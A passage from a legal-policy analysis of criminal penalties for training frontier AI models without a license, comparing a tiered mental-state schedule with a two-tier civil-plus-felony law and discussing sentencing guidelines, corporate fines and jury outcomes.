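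| Operating a reactor without a license | 28 | 78–97 months |
| The same, with intent to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation | 42 | 30 years to life |

The pollution guideline assigns the same levels to negligent and knowing violations. Until November 2025, its notes explained that it assumed knowing conduct and that a lower sentence might be appropriate for negligence. The Commission removed that advice when it abolished formal departures from the guidelines, though judges can still give negligent polluters a lower sentence. The range of 21 to 27 months is above the one-year maximum for a first negligent violation, so the guidelines would recommend the full year.

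Export crimes all require willfulness, so their guideline distinguishes them by the kind of control the defendant evaded. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Shih*, an engineer convicted over semiconductor exports to China argued that offense level 26 was only for conduct as serious as the other crimes at that level, which include financial dealings with countries that support terrorism. The court upheld level 26 in 2024 because the government had imposed the controls for national security reasons. Prosecutors in a training case could argue for a higher level on the same ground if Congress gave national security as a reason for the license.

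No sentencing guideline covers unlicensed training. When a felony has no guideline, judges apply the most similar one if any is close enough. A defense lawyer could propose the pollution guideline, which would start at level 6, or zero to six months, because a training run discharges nothing. Prosecutors could propose the national security export guideline, which would give a range of 63 to 78 months. For the executive in variant (d), the choice of guideline might affect her sentence more than the jury's findings about her mental state. A licensing law should direct the Commission to write a guideline that follows the tiers.

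Recent experience counts against the alternative of having Congress create one broad felony and leave all the grading to the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), set to take effect on November 1, delete 26 adjustments that had not applied to anyone in five fiscal years. One added 11 levels for ordinary pollution that was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Another took off three levels for people who had carried a weapon onto an aircraft through "mere negligence". A third did the same for some people who had handled chemicals without knowing that others would use them to make illegal drugs.

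This is weak evidence, because some of the guidelines behind these adjustments were rarely used. But if unlicensed training cases are rare too, adjustments for them could disappear the same way, whereas only Congress can remove a tier from a statute.

Judges have even less guidance for fining companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) has a chapter on organizations, but its formula for fines covers only listed offenses, which do not include pollution or export crimes. Judges set fines for those crimes using general factors, such as the size of the company and the need to remove its illegal gains. They would do the same for unlicensed training unless the Commission added it to the list.

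### A simpler law with two tiers

Congress could replace the schedule with a civil penalty for any violation and one felony for willful violations, as in export law. Suppose the civil penalty could reach twice the cost of the run and the felony carried up to 20 years in prison. The executives in variants (a), (b) and (c) would face no prison time, although their companies could owe up to $600 million. Those in (d), (e) and (f) would all face the same 20-year maximum.

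The main advantage is that most cases would not involve a dispute about anyone's state of mind. The regulator would prove the size of the training run and that it was unlicensed, then collect a penalty. Courts would not have to decide what "knowingly" covers or when carelessness becomes gross negligence, and engineers would not risk prison for a bad estimate.

The middle tiers might also rarely apply, since few frontier executives would be unaware of the law and few real cases would resemble variant (c). The regulator could still adjust civil penalties based on fault, as in export law.

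The full schedule treats both the least and the most culpable offenders more fairly. The two-tier law exposes the careful developer in variant (a) to the same $600 million maximum as a company that lied, and relies on the regulator to seek less. It also sets the same maximum sentence for an executive who endangers people as for one who does not. A judge can sentence them differently, but the law itself gives an executive who has already started an illegal run little additional reason to stop when a test shows the model is dangerous. Under the full schedule, continuing after that test would raise her maximum from 10 years to 20.

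Lesser charges also make a complete acquittal less likely. Suppose jurors have a 90% chance of finding that an executive knew the size of her run and the missing license, and a 60% chance of finding that she also knew it was illegal. Under the two-tier law, she has a 40% chance of acquittal. Under the full schedule, the probabilities are:

- willful violation: 60%
- knowing violation only: 30%
- neither: 10%.

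The 60% might be lower in practice. Some jurors who would have convicted her of the willful felony rather than let her go free might settle for the knowing one. Prosecutors could also offer the three-year felony in exchange for a plea.

The two-tier law would therefore produce fewer disputes about mental state, but the outcome of the remaining one would determine whether the conduct was a 20-year felony or no crime at all. A company with excellent lawyers would have a strong reason to fight it.

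The full schedule seems better than the two-tier law if Congress defines each mental state in the statute and ties it to facts that a developer must record. If the statute left "knowingly" and "negligently" undefined, the two-tier law would probably work better, because vague tiers would cause disputes over mental state without making the penalties fairer.

Congress could also keep only some of the tiers. Gross negligence would be the easiest to drop, because a civil penalty can still reach the company and prosecutors rarely charge people for carelessness alone. The knowing felony is harder to replace, since without it an executive who deliberately trained far above the threshold would be acquitted if jurors doubted that she understood the law. A law with a civil penalty, a knowing felony and higher maximum penalties for illegality, danger and hostile purpose would keep most of the schedule's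 advantages without requiring juries to decide how careless an engineer had been.
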